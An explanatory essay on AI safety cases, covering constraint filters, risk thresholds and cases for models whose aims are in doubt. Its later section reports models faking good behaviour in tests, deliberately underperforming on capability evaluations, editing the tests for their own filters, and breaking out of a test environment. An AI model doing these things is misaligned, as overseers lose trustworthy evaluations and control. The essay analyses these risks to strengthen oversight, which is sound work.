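This objection matters a great deal for constraint layers. Engineers usually try to eliminate a hazard first, then reduce the risk from any hazard that remains, and finally document the remaining risk so that a named person or body can accept it. A filter belongs to the second stage. Before relying on one to keep a model from explaining how to make a weapon, a developer should be able to explain why the model has that knowledge and whether removing the relevant texts from its training data would have worked.

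British safety regulation also requires more than staying under a threshold. Risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the invented calculation, an assistant that adds 7.8 deaths a year passes a threshold of 10, but the developer would still have to add another safeguard if it was cheap and would save several of those lives.

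Feakins and colleagues also object to gaps in reasoning. One AI template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with test results alone, without any argument for why they would justify it. Clymer and colleagues' example is open to a similar complaint, since the only evidence for several of its subclaims is "expert assessment". That is excusable in a template for an imaginary company, but a real company would have to explain who the experts were and how they reached their view.

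Such gaps can lead to "paper safety", a document that exists to confirm a decision already made. Some AI researchers think safety cases encourage this. Ryan Greenblatt argues that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and co-authors object that a developer could stop testing once it had one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe safety cases done badly, because a proper one gathers evidence about risk throughout development and remains under review after release. This is a good defence of the method, but developers in a hurry may well produce bad safety cases.

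Clymer and colleagues' template already meets part of the engineers' criticism. It requires red teaming and repairs for as long as the assistant is available, and the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the template, describes a safety case as an ongoing process. However, the template takes the finished model as given. A company that adds a layer to somebody else's model has to start there, but the engineers are right that a company that trained the model itself should start its case much earlier.

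Barrett and colleagues raise a newer worry. AI can now help write the safety case, so the document may be coherent even though nobody who relies on it understands it. They propose that whoever approves a deployment should state what they do and don't understand about the system, and be able to predict how it would behave if conditions changed. They tried the method on two scenarios and found that it improved the analysis, but have not yet tested it with real decision-makers.

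### When the model's own aims are in doubt

Clymer and colleagues' template relies on the claim that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. They give two reasons to believe it isn't faking good behaviour. One is that a model with bad aims would be unlikely to want to help novices make weapons. The other is that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. The first reason is still fairly convincing for that harm. The second dates from 2025 and has weakened as models have got better at recognising tests.

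The template also leaves out harm the model might do by itself. It treats novices as the only source of serious risk and states that the assistant can't cause large-scale harm on its own. Developers can no longer assume this about their most capable models, as OpenAI found when its models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

The developer can't simply add this extra risk to the uplift model, because that model depends on the limits of human patience. Six months of obstacles make most novices give up, but an AI system has no job to return to and isn't deterred by losing an account. The developer would need separate estimates for the system's aims and for the layer's miss rate against the system itself, which red teaming by people doesn't provide.

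*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's list of claims that could address this risk:

- The model isn't capable of carrying out tasks autonomously.
- It applies human values even in new situations and without instructions.
- It reliably follows instructions, and those instructions rule out serious harm.
- People and AI monitors detect harmful actions and prevent them.
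- The model lacks the access or permissions it would need to do harm.

The framework lets the company rely on one or more of these claims, as long as they cover every plausible route to severe harm. Strict permissions might be enough for the payment agent with its daily limit. For a general assistant, the developer also needs at least one of the first three claims, which are about the model.

Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model with bad aims could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth as good as the best humans' and an awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one. This argument does not require proving what the model's aims are. Six outside reviewers spent about four months of working time on it, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026)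 praises its clarity but finds serious gaps.

The reviewers' best counterexamples are two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. A model with the same access could do as much damage on purpose, and catching it afterwards wouldn't undo the harm.

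The reviewers also thought that DeepMind's tests only weakly supported the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately doing badly on them. It was also unclear whether the system under review was the model alone or included its guardrails, tools and memory. This omission is critical for a case that involves a layer. If the model is harmless only with its guardrails, the developer has to show that they will stay on, and otherwise should test the model without them.

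A developer that doubts a model's aims would therefore have to add several claims to the misuse template. It would have to show that the model tried its hardest in tests of its abilities and that it behaves the same way in tests as in monitored use. It would also need evidence from training, such as records that outsiders could check for rewards that might have taught the model to deceive. Feakins and colleagues sketch such a case for a model that behaves well in order to hide other aims, with evidence from development, release and later monitoring. They use published research instead of results from a real system, so their sketch illustrates what evidence developers would have to collect but doesn't show that anyone can collect it.

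The developer also has to protect the evidence. Barrett and colleagues point out that an attack on the tools and records behind a safety case is one way harm can occur. If an AI agent writes most of a company's code, it may also write the tests for the filter that is supposed to constrain it. Someone else then has to check those tests, and the agent should not be able to edit the results.
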